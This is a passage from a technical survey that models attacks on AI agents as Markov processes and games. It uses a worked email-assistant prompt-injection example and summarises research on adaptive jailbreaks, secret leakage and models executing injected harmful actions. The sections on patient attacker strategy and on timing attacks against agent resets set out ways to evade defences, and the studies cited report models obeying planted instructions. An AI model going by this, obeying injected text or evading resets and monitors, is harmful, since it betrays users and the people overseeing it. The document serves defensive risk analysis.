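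### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process separates the choice of action from its effects. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability $P(j\mid i,a)$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under action $a$, and a goal or a set of costs. If the player's policy depends only on the current state, the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, and the earlier matrix calculations apply.

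Kreidl gives a small example in which the defender makes the choices. The system is normal, under attack or failed, and at each step the defender can wait, defend or reset. Suppose that attacks begin in 10% of normal steps, and an attack that nobody resists has a 20% chance per step of causing a failure. A reset always works and costs 10. Defending costs 4 per step and has a 50% chance of ending the attack before it can do anything else. An attack costs nothing until it causes a failure. The average costs per step are:

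| Policy while under attack | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Wait, and reset after a failure | 0.63 |
| Defend, and reset after a failure | 0.70 |
| Reset at once | 0.91 |

Waiting has the lowest average cost, even though it leads to the most failures. If defending cost 2 per step instead of 4, its average cost would fall to 0.42 and it would be the best policy. Kreidl concludes more generally that constant countermeasures can cost more than the occasional failures they prevent.

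The calculation assumes that the defender's actions don't change how often attacks occur. If attackers noticed that nobody resisted and attacked five times as often, waiting would cost 1.25 per step. The policy that had the lowest cost would then cost more than defending did at the old frequency. A decision process with only one decision-maker leaves out this reaction.

### When the attacker needs no memory

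Now let the attacker make the choices, with the aim of maximising the chance of ever reaching harm. Let $x_i$ be the highest chance that any policy can achieve from state $i$. It equals 1 in "harm" and 0 in any state from which harm is impossible. For the other states, *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives the equation

$$x_i=\max_a\sum_j P(j\mid i,a)\,x_j.$$

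The attacker considers each action, averages the values of the states it can lead to and picks the action with the highest average. The equation does not depend on how the attack reached state $i$. If two attacks are in the same state and face the same rules, any future policy is available to both and works equally well for both, so a policy that is best for one is best for the other. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) cites the general result that a process with finitely many states and bounded rewards has an optimal policy that uses no memory or randomness.

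Suppose the email assistant has stored a hostile note, and the attacker can either be patient and leave the note for ordinary requests to trigger, or be hasty and send further messages that draw attention to it. The invented probabilities per request are:

| Action | Tool control | Detected | Still persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Hasty | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A patient attacker eventually gains tool control with probability 0.25/0.30, or 83%, compared with 75% for a hasty one. The attacker should therefore be patient at every request, however long the note has been there. An attacker who follows this rule is reacting to the state of the attack, but the sequence of states is still a Markov chain, so adaptivity alone does not violate the Markov property.

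The result holds only if the attacker has no deadline. If the attacker has only a few requests left before a scheduled wipe of the notes, the best action depends on how many remain. Each figure in the next table is the chance of gaining tool control before the wipe if the attacker takes the given action now and the best actions afterwards.

| Requests left | Patient now | Hasty now |
|---|---|---|
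| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 72% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 78% | 75% |

This attacker should be patient until two requests remain and hasty from then on. The attacker needs to track only the number of requests left, and the process is Markov if the state includes that number. In a chain that records only "persistent", the transition probabilities would change as the deadline approached, so the chain would not be time-homogeneous.

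The theorem also assumes that the attacker can see the state and that the rules stay fixed. Even then, it establishes only that an optimal attacker needs no memory, and a real one might switch tactics for no strategic reason. The theorem is still useful for calculating a worst case. If an attacker has two actions in each of three states, an analyst needs to check only eight policies, and the worst of them is at least as bad for the defender as anything an attacker with unlimited memory could do with the same actions.

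### A target the attacker cannot see

Memory becomes valuable when the attacker can't tell what kind of target it faces. Suppose targets come in two equally common types. Exploit A works half the time on the first type and never on the second, and exploit B does the reverse. The attacker has four tries and sees only whether each one succeeds.

An attacker who always uses A succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1{16})$, or 47%. One who tosses a coin before each try has a 1/4 chance every time, which gives $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68%. A better attacker keeps track of $b$, the probability that the target is the first type, and uses the exploit more likely to work. After A fails, Bayes' rule changes $b$ to

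$$\frac{b\times\frac12}{1-b\times\frac12}=\frac{b}{2-b}.$$

Starting from 1/2, one failure of A lowers $b$ to 1/3. The target is now twice as likely to be the second type as the first, so the attacker switches to B, which works with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12$, or 1/3. If B also fails, $b$ returns to 1/2 because A and B have each failed once. Both tries in a pair fail half the time, so the attacker has a 75% chance of succeeding within four tries.

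| Attacker policy | Hazard at try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Success within four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/18 | 47% |
| Coin toss | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 68% |
| Bayesian switching | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 75% |

The targets and exploits are the same in every row, but the hazard falls, stays flat or alternates depending on the attacker's policy. A hazard measured with one automated attacker may therefore have the wrong shape for another.

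The probability $b$ is the attacker's belief state. If "not yet compromised" is the only state before success, the learner's hazard seems to change with time. Including the belief splits that state into two with constant transition probabilities, so the process is Markov even though the attacker is learning. From a belief of 1/2, the next try succeeds with probability 1/4 and otherwise lowers the belief to 1/3. From 1/3, the next try succeeds with probability 1/3 and otherwise returns the belief to 1/2.

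An attacker who decided in advance to use A, B, A and B would also succeed 75% of the time, because an attacker stops after succeeding and so the only feedback it can act on is failure. An alternating hazard therefore doesn't prove that the attacker is learning. Learning matters more if failures are informative. If an error message after the first failure revealed the target's type, the attacker would succeed 94% of the time on the first type and 88% on the second, for an average of 91%. Defenders can reduce this advantage by making failures look alike. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in tests on language models that attackers that remember their failures succeed more often.

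Models with hidden states, called partially observed Markov decision processes, are much harder to solve because the belief (the probabilities assigned to the hidden states) can take infinitely many values even when there are only a few states. According to *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021), optimal policies in such models can require infinite memory, and no algorithm can calculate, or even approximate, the best chance of reaching a target in every case. Small examples and models with a fixed number of steps remain manageable.

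Defenders can also base decisions on belief states. In the earlier AgentShield example, the probability that a session contained an attack was 81% after an alarm and 7.3% without one. If a reset carries a loss of 1 and leaving an attack in place carries a loss of 10, the defender should reset whenever that probability exceeds 10%, which here happens only after an alarm.

*ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) applies this approach to company networks, using a defender that holds a belief about which stage the attacker has reached. The defender blocks traffic from suspicious parts of the network, and reinstalls every computer once continued blocking is likely to cost more than reinstalling. In simulations, combining the two actions cost less than using only one. But the simulated attacker moves with fixed probabilities, except on routes the defender has blocked. The model therefore doesn't cover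 an attacker who knows the defender's rule and goes quiet until the blocking stops.

### When both sides choose

If both players choose actions, the transition probability becomes $P(j\mid i,a,d)$, where $d$ is the defender's action. The model is then a Markov game, or stochastic game. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that each player's environment is no longer fixed once the other begins to adapt.

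Suppose a defender has time each day to inspect either an agent's notes or its list of scheduled tasks, and the attacker hides an instruction in one of them. If the defender always inspects the notes, an attacker who knows this will use the task list and succeed every time. If the defender tosses a coin each day to choose, the attacker succeeds only half the time, wherever it hides the instruction. The defender needs to choose randomly here but doesn't need to remember what happened on earlier days. The attacker may not need memory either. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) proves that, in a finite game where the defender has finitely many actions, an attacker who has an optimal strategy also has one that depends only on the present state, although it may have to be random.

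This result is about play against the best possible defender. Against an ordinary one with habits, an attacker can gain by remembering what the defender did. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, classify attackers by how long they keep such memories. Their example is a hospital that audits access to patient records by a series of temporary employees, each of whom learns how strict the audits are and then leaves. In round $t$, a $k$-adaptive adversary uses only the most recent

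$$t \bmod (k+1)$$

outcomes. With $k=2$, the attacker uses no outcomes in the opening round, then one, then two, then forgets everything and starts again. An attacker with $k=0$ is oblivious and never responds to outcomes, while one with $k=\infty$ is fully adaptive and remembers the whole game. For an AI service, an automated attacker that starts from scratch with each new account would be $k$-adaptive, but one that copies its logs from one account to the next would be fully adaptive.

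Blocki and colleagues reject a seemingly simpler definition, in which the attacker always remembers the last $k$ outcomes, because such an attacker can effectively extend its memory beyond $k$ by leaving itself reminders. For example, an attacker who remembers only the latest exchange could write the number of failed attempts into every message, and so keep a count going back to the start.

Regret measures how much better the best policy on a given list would have done than the defender, in hindsight, against an attacker who adapts within each window. Against an oblivious attacker, efficient algorithms can keep the average regret close to zero. If $k$ is 1 or more, no efficient algorithm can do this in every game unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Against a fully adaptive attacker, no algorithm can, efficient or not. For example, such an attacker could respond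 to the defender's first action for the rest of the game, so the defender would never find out what a different start would have led to.

### FlipIt and unpredictable timing

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which timing is the only decision. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a cryptographic key. Either can move at any time to take control, but who is in control stays hidden until someone moves. Each player tries to maximize a score that rises with time in control and falls with each move they make.

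Suppose a defender resets an agent once a day on average, and an attacker retakes it once a day on average. The table gives the share of time the attacker controls the agent.

| Timing of resets | Attacker who times each move as well as possible | Attacker who moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 24 hours | Nearly 100% | 37% |
| At random, 24 hours apart on average | 63% | 50% |

An attacker who has learned a regular reset timetable can retake the agent just after each reset. The defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution, so that past resets don't help predict the next one. The attacker can then do no better than space its moves evenly. Exponential waiting times were a doubtful assumption about attackers' behavior, but here the defender can produce them by choosing when to reset. A regular timetable is better, however, against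 an attacker who moves at random and learns nothing.

According to *QFlip* (2019), the original work found that a "greedy" strategy, which adapts to information gained about the opponent, does best against both periodic and exponential timing but isn't always optimal. *QFlip* models the game as a Markov decision process and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find good timing. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied lessons from the game to password resets, key rotation, refreshing virtual machines and cloud auditing. Deciding when to wipe an agent's memory and replace its access tokens is a similar scheduling problem.

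*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a related game with several components, limited resources on both sides and a defender whose actions the attacker can fully observe. In this game, periodic defence and a non-adaptive random attack are best responses to each other, so unpredictable timing is not always best for the defender.

Regular resets can work better than random ones. Suppose the attacker sees every reset, starts work at once and needs six hours to regain control. Resets exactly every five hours would always interrupt the attack. Random resets with the same average interval would sometimes leave gaps of more than six hours, and the attacker would be in control 30% of the time. Unpredictable timing helps little against an attacker who sees each reset anyway, whereas a limit on the longest gap stops any attack that takes longer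 than that limit.

### A model of testing and repair

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and responds, whereas in FlipIt neither player has to announce a plan. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game to study how much a defender should spend on finding and repairing weaknesses in an AI system.

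They begin without a strategic attacker, and ask when testing and repair will eventually cover every attack. They make three assumptions. Testing has at least some fixed chance $\epsilon$ of finding each remaining attack in every round, whatever has happened before. The defender repairs every weakness found before the next round. No later update undoes an earlier repair. If there are $N$ possible attacks, the chance that any remain after $t$ rounds is then at most

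$$N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

If each of 1,000 attacks has a 1% chance of being found in each round, 1,152 rounds are enough to cover them all with 99% probability. Full coverage can take far fewer rounds when repairs generalise. If each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random and a repair covers only that attack, full coverage takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average falls to about 225 rounds.

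The assumptions are demanding. The value of $\epsilon$ has to hold for the attack that is hardest to find, which a team is unlikely to know about. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken earlier protection, and that a database of old tests does not prevent this unless the system still passes them. The guarantee also weakens if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer conversations. Each attack still gets repaired eventually, but at any given time there may be others that nobody has found.

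The game itself concerns one weakness that both sides are looking for. The defender finds it at rate $m$. The attacker chooses an effort $a$ and finds it at rate $ra$. Both search times are exponential, so the chance that the attacker gets there first is

$$\frac{ra}{ra+m}.$$

If the attacker wins, the compromise lasts until the defender repairs it, at rate $\mu$. The attacker gains $v$ per unit of time while the compromise lasts and pays $c_A$ for each unit of effort, in advance. The main result is that attacking is not worth any effort when

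$$m\mu\ge\frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Faster repair can make up for slower discovery, because a short compromise is worth less to the attacker. If automation let the attacker do the same work with a tenth of the effort, the defender would need to raise the product of the discovery and repair rates tenfold to maintain the same deterrence.

When attacking is still worthwhile, the attacker's best response gives a compromise probability of $1-\sqrt{m\mu c_A/(vr)}$. The next table uses their illustrative values $v=4$, $r=1$ and $c_A=1$. It compares the model's result with a forecast that holds the attacker's effort fixed, as a fitted chain would.

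| Improvement in defence | Compromise probability before | Forecast with the old effort | With the attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate from 0.25 to 0.5, repair rate 1 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Discovery rate from 1 to 2, repair rate 1 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Repair rate from 1 to 2, discovery rate 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% |

The fixed forecast can be wrong in either direction. In the first row, the attacker works harder to stay in the race, so the improvement achieves less than expected. In the second, attacking has become unattractive enough that the attacker works less. Under the fixed forecast, faster repair doesn't change the probability of compromise, because repair happens after the compromise. But the attacker responds to faster repair by working less, and the probability falls by 21 percentage points.

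Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan find that when repair speed is fixed and existing defences are too weak to deter attacks, the defender should pay for full deterrence only if raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than $Lc_A/(2vr)$, where $L$ is the defender's loss per unit of compromise time. Otherwise it is cheaper to accept some risk. When it is best to invest in both discovery and repair while attacks continue, cheaper repair shortens compromises but does not change their probability.

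The paper's simulations match the formulas closely, but they draw waiting times from the same exponential distributions that the formulas assume, so they check the algebra but do not validate the model. The model also assumes that the attacker can see how fast the defender finds and repairs weaknesses. Few outsiders could know this about a real company, and the defence will not deter an attacker who underestimates it.

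### Interval Markov chains

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's policy can give each transition probability a range instead of guessing a single value. This produces an interval Markov chain, which Sproston (2018) describes in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* as an ordinary chain with intervals in place of exact probabilities. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines an "adversary" as any choice of probabilities within the intervals such that each row of the transition matrix adds up to 1. The worst and best choices give upper and lower bounds on the chance of harm.

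For the email assistant's original chain, with its 33.3% chance of harm, suppose the forward and detection probabilities have these ranges, and staying in the same state takes up the rest:

| State | Chance of moving forward | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Persistent | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Tool control | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The worst case takes the highest chance of moving forward and the lowest chance of detection in every state:

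$$\frac{0.4}{0.5}\times\frac{0.35}{0.37}\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}=63\%.$$

The probability of harm ranges from 13% in the best case to 63% in the worst. A defender who needs to know whether the risk is acceptable might find that range useless. If the detection ranges all started at zero, the worst case would be certain harm.

The usual objection to such bounds is that they are too loose, since the worst values in all the states may never occur together. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two models of a decision problem with the same total uncertainty. One lets the probabilities vary independently in each state, and the other links them through shared factors. The same policy's worst-case reward was 10–13% higher in the linked model, so treating the states separately made the policy look worse. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a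 "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" model, which limits how many of the probabilities can differ from their original values. If only one of the email assistant's three states can have its worst values while the others keep their original ones, the upper bound falls from 63% to 44%.

Whether that restriction is justified depends on why the probabilities are uncertain. If they were estimated from separate small experiments, three bad errors in the same direction are unlikely. If they are uncertain because the attacker may be more skilled than expected, that skill could push all three to their worst values, and the 63% would be realistic.

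The bounds are often more useful for comparing defences than for stating the risk. Suppose a scan adds 0.1 to the chance of detection in "persistent" and takes it from the chance of staying there. For any one choice of probabilities within the intervals, the scan cuts the chance of harm by between 19% and 37%. It also lowers the upper bound from 63% to 50% and the lower bound from 13% to 9%, but the ranges with and without the scan overlap so much that comparing them can obscure the benefit. Comparing separate bounds ignores the fact that the same uncertain probabilities affect the system in both cases.

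The intervals can also apply to each available action, which turns a Markov decision process into an interval one. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) derives probabilistic guarantees for such models when the intervals come from sampled data. These guarantees cover the process that produced the data. If every sample came from attacks written before the defence existed, the true probability against an attacker who has studied the defence can lie far outside the interval. Pulipaka and colleagues' defence let through 6.2% of attempts by an attacker who ignored it and 64.6% by one who adapted to it, so an interval around the first figure would have had to be extremely wide to include the second.

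### Defences tested against fixed and adaptive attacks

The gap in Pulipaka and colleagues' results is not unusual. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on extra text or markers in the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online competition found 265 successful attacks against one of these defences and 178 against the other.

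Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper. They also deliberately gave the attacker a great deal of computing power. Their rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, and would be too high to use as the transition probability for a typical hostile email.

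Other tests found smaller but still large differences between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, so a ranking based on fixed attacks may not hold against adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested.

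Defences outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a system that adapted its strategy to the defender. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to do so. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This agrees with David C's advice to rely on non-AI controls. However, the filter only had to keep secrets out of a reply, so the result does not show whether such a filter would stop an agent from doing damage through a tool before replying.

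In decision-process terms, a test with fixed attacks estimates $P(j\mid i,a)$ for the few actions on its list, while an adaptive test searches for the action with the highest value. The best attack it finds gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since the search may have missed a better one. This matters most when the search finds nothing. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never had a success to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because a search without feedback can't improve its attacks, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

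## Estimating the probabilities and checking the fit

The chains, decision processes and games all need transition probabilities. Testers who have recorded enough attacks step by step can estimate them by counting. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, including steps on which the attack stayed where it was, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{c_i},\qquad c_i=\sum_j c_{ij}.$$

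Suppose testers plant hostile notes in copies of the email assistant and record what happens at the next 200 requests. The attack stays in "persistent" after 140 of them, moves to tool control after 50 and ends in detection after 10. Dividing each count by 200 gives estimated probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the same as in the original chain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.20 to 0.31 for the move to tool control and 0.03 to 0.09 for detection.

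These are Wilson intervals, which contain every rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events. If all attempts fail or all succeed, its interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 observations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones based on the beta distribution.

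### Rare stages

If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An attack with success probability $p$ fails 100 times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3%. The result rules out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. If all $n$ attempts fail, the upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

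One rare stage can account for nearly all the uncertainty in a chain. Suppose testers observe 100 attempts at each of three stages:

| Stage | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% | 1.4 |
| Second | 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 31 |

The estimated chance of passing all three stages is 0.3%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, uncertainty about the third would leave a range of 0.05% to 1.6% for the overall chance, so thousands more tests of the first two stages would barely narrow it. Another 900 attempts at the third stage, with nine more successes, would narrow the interval for that stage's rate to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

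The late stages of an attack are often the hardest to measure because few attempts reach them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's memory manager stored a planted memory in only 5.5% of Pulipaka and colleagues' attempts, so 1,000 attempts would give about 55 chances to observe the next stage. Testers can instead put the memory in place themselves and collect as many observations as they want, but the estimate is then right only if those memories resemble the ones real attackers manage to store.

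### Attempts that are not independent

The 3% limit also assumes that the 100 attempts are independent. This is doubtful if one attacker wrote them all, or if testers repeated the same few scenarios.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) ran five small language models through 128 scenarios, up to ten times each. In each scenario, the content provided for a task included an instruction to do something the user had not asked for, such as deleting a file instead of summarising it. Hagverdiyev counted choosing a harmful action and carrying it out as separate events, as a chain model requires. The models chose an action outside the user's task in 2,054 of 6,374 decisions (32%), and a service with broad permissions carried out 1,649 of those actions (80%). The 6,374 decisions exclude invalid responses and runs in which the model never read the hostile content.

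For one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, the service carried out a harmful action in 454 of 1,280 decisions, or 35.5%. If all 1,280 were independent, the 95% interval would be 33% to 38%. Hagverdiyev instead resampled the 128 scenarios, keeping each one's ten repetitions together, and got 27% to 44%. That is about as wide as the interval from 128 independent decisions, so the repetitions added almost no information.

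When the service allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed, it carried out no harmful action for any model. For a model with 1,280 valid decisions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 0.23% if the decisions are independent, but 2.3% if each scenario counts only once. Resampling gives an interval of zero width, which Hagverdiyev warns does not imply certainty about unseen tasks. The main remaining risk is harm from a request that the permission list allows, since the fixed check blocks all others. Repeating the scenarios would not address that risk.

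Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each source supplies $m$ attempts whose results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be for mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. At the estimated $\rho$ of 0.74, those 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. If attempts by the same attacker were equally correlated, 100 failed attempts, ten by each of ten attackers, would give an upper limit of roughly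 20% for the success rate, instead of the 3% for independent attempts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation but need data from a reasonable number of sources. In one of Qiu's tests, all 40 tasks in a sample came from a single software project. Resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Similarly, a thousand attempts by one attacker do not show how much attackers differ.

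### Runs that stop early

Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of steps. If they stop the email assistant's original chain after five requests, 13% of attacks have ended in harm and 35% are unfinished. Counting the unfinished attacks as harmless gives an estimate of 13% for the share that eventually cause harm, and dropping them gives 20%. The true share is 33%, because 57% of the unfinished attacks would go on to cause harm, since most of them have already stored a note or gained control of a tool.

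Counting moves avoids both errors. An unfinished run contributes only the moves that the testers saw, and the absorbing-chain calculation estimates what would have followed. This works if the model is right and the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run would have continued. A fixed step limit meets the second condition, but a defender who steps in because an attack looks close to success violates it, so the model should treat that intervention as a separate ending.

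The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, does the same for waiting times. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) shows why this matters in tests of whether hostile agents could win over a population of AI agents. Within 20 rounds, attackers succeeded in all four runs in which the agents' reasons were hidden and in none of the four in which they were visible. In runs of up to 60 rounds, the attack succeeded in three of the four with visible reasons, so the 20-round results don't show that visible reasons prevent it. The median time to success was 19 rounds with hidden reasons and 39 with visible ones, but with so few runs this difference could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.22$).

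*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) combines Kaplan–Meier curves with a hazard model that has a separate baseline for each step. A tester could apply the same design to attacks and compare the baselines, which would be about equal if the hazard were constant.

### Expert judgement

When no data exist, analysts ask experts for estimates. The two studies below estimate how much AI would help attackers rather than how often AI systems are compromised, but their methods would work for either question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and makes each success probability conditional on completing the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires. The researchers asked their experts to estimate only one of those steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025)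 collected estimates from nine cybersecurity experts over two rounds. Its ransomware model alone had ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so a full set would have taken 50 estimates from each expert. To save work, the researchers skipped factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that an expert's range expresses the expert's uncertainty within the model. An answer of "20% to 40%" does not mean that some attacks succeed 20% of the time and others 40%. A simulation should therefore draw one value from the range and use it for every attack in that run. Drawing a new value for each attack would average out the expert's error and make the forecast look far too certain.

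Analysts can also combine expert opinion with data. Suppose an expert's best guess is that an attempt at one stage has a 1% chance of success, and the analyst gives that guess as much weight as 100 trials. If 100 real attempts then all fail, the estimate falls to 0.5%. The upper limit is 1.5%, about half the limit from the data alone, and this extra precision comes entirely from trusting the expert.

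*Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates replacing the human panel with language models, which would make it practical to estimate the many probabilities in a large risk model. Because different language models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among ten of them would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

### TRACETOCHAIN

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) combines estimation and checking in one procedure, TRACETOCHAIN. The procedure converts records of AI agents doing ordinary tasks into an absorbing Markov chain that ends in success or failure.

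The software first defines the states. It describes each event in a record by features such as the type of tool, whether the agent was retrying and any error code, then groups similar events into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates the events most clearly.

Next, it counts moves between states, with unfinished runs contributing only the moves seen before they stopped. It adds one imaginary observation to every possible move, so that a move absent from the records does not get a probability of exactly zero. With $m$ intermediate states and two endings, the estimate is

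$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

If $m$ is 5 and none of 100 moves from a state went to a given destination, the estimate for that destination is 1/107, or 0.9%. With only ten recorded moves, and still none to that destination, it would be 1/17, or 5.9%. This smoothing may be harmless for common moves, but in an attack model it could account for most of the estimated risk. It would also give a positive probability to a move that the system makes impossible, such as sending mail outside the company with a tool that cannot do so.

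The procedure then tests whether the state before the present one helps to predict the next. It compares the first-order chain with a second-order chain, which has separate probabilities for each pair of latest states. The extra detail always fits the existing data at least as well, so the Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges for it:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ell,$$

where $k$ is the number of free parameters and $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The model with the lower AIC wins. With five intermediate states, a full second-order chain has 150 free probabilities and a first-order chain has 30, so the second-order chain must raise $\ell$ by more than 120 to win.

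A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares predicted and observed times to success. It measures the largest gap between two curves, each showing the share of successful runs finished by a given step. TRACETOCHAIN accepts the chain only if this test gives a p-value above 0.05 and the first-order model has the lowest AIC.

Finally, the software calculates intervals in two ways. One uses the smoothed counts, and the other resamples whole runs and refits the chain each time. In one example, the estimated chance of going straight from "retry" to success was 3.4%, with an interval of 0.4% to 9.2%. The paper carries this uncertainty through to the forecasts.

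### How well it recovered known chains

For the main test, the researchers simulated seven agent frameworks by generating 400 runs for each from a known absorbing chain. They added noise to the event features and left about 5% of the runs unfinished. They then used TRACETOCHAIN to fit a chain to half of the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. The last column shows the largest gap, at any step up to 50, between the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded.

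| Simulated framework | States found | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Largest error in share succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5 | 1.000 | 0.048 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 0.992 | 0.052 |
| Chain-of-thought agent | 5 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Toolformer | 5 | 1.000 | 0.052 |
| BabyAGI | 6 | 0.776 | 0.053 |
| AutoGPT | 6 | 0.987 | 0.039 |
| AgentBench | 5 | 0.988 | 0.021 |

The largest error, 5.3 percentage points, is small. With 200 test runs, the observed share at a single step has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so sampling noise alone could produce an error of about this size.

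The high p-values are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear to be. If a model is correct, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that seven independent p-values are all at least 0.776 is about 3 in 100,000. A likely reason they are so high is that the standard test assumes continuous time, while these runs succeed after a whole number of steps, which makes the test less likely to reject a poor fit. The test also uses only successful runs, so a chain that predicted the right timing but half the true success rate could pass it, although the error column would show the error in the success rate.

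In another experiment, the researchers generated 15 sets of runs from second-order chains, for which the first-order assumption is false. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the assumption for none of the sets, while AIC rejected it for all 15. Many different processes produce similar times to success, so a good fit to those times is weak evidence for the Markov property. Small samples make the test even less sensitive. With ten successful attacks, it would reject only if the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions exceeded about 41 percentage points.

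According to *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013), AIC does not reliably find a Markov chain's true order, even with unlimited data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) usually penalizes each parameter more heavily. It reliably finds the true order given unlimited data, but performs worse than AIC in small samples.

### Evidence from real models

Because the researchers simulated the runs from Markov chains, the experiment could not show whether real agents are Markov. They left real records from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench for later because event features must first be defined consistently. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) has since built state diagrams from real coding agents, including one with 25 states from 2,000 runs, so at least the first step is feasible.

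Research on real conversations suggests that the first-order assumption is often only approximate. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly earlier behaviour in a conversation predicts that a model will repeat it. The latest turn mattered most, but the turns two and three back still had a noticeable effect.

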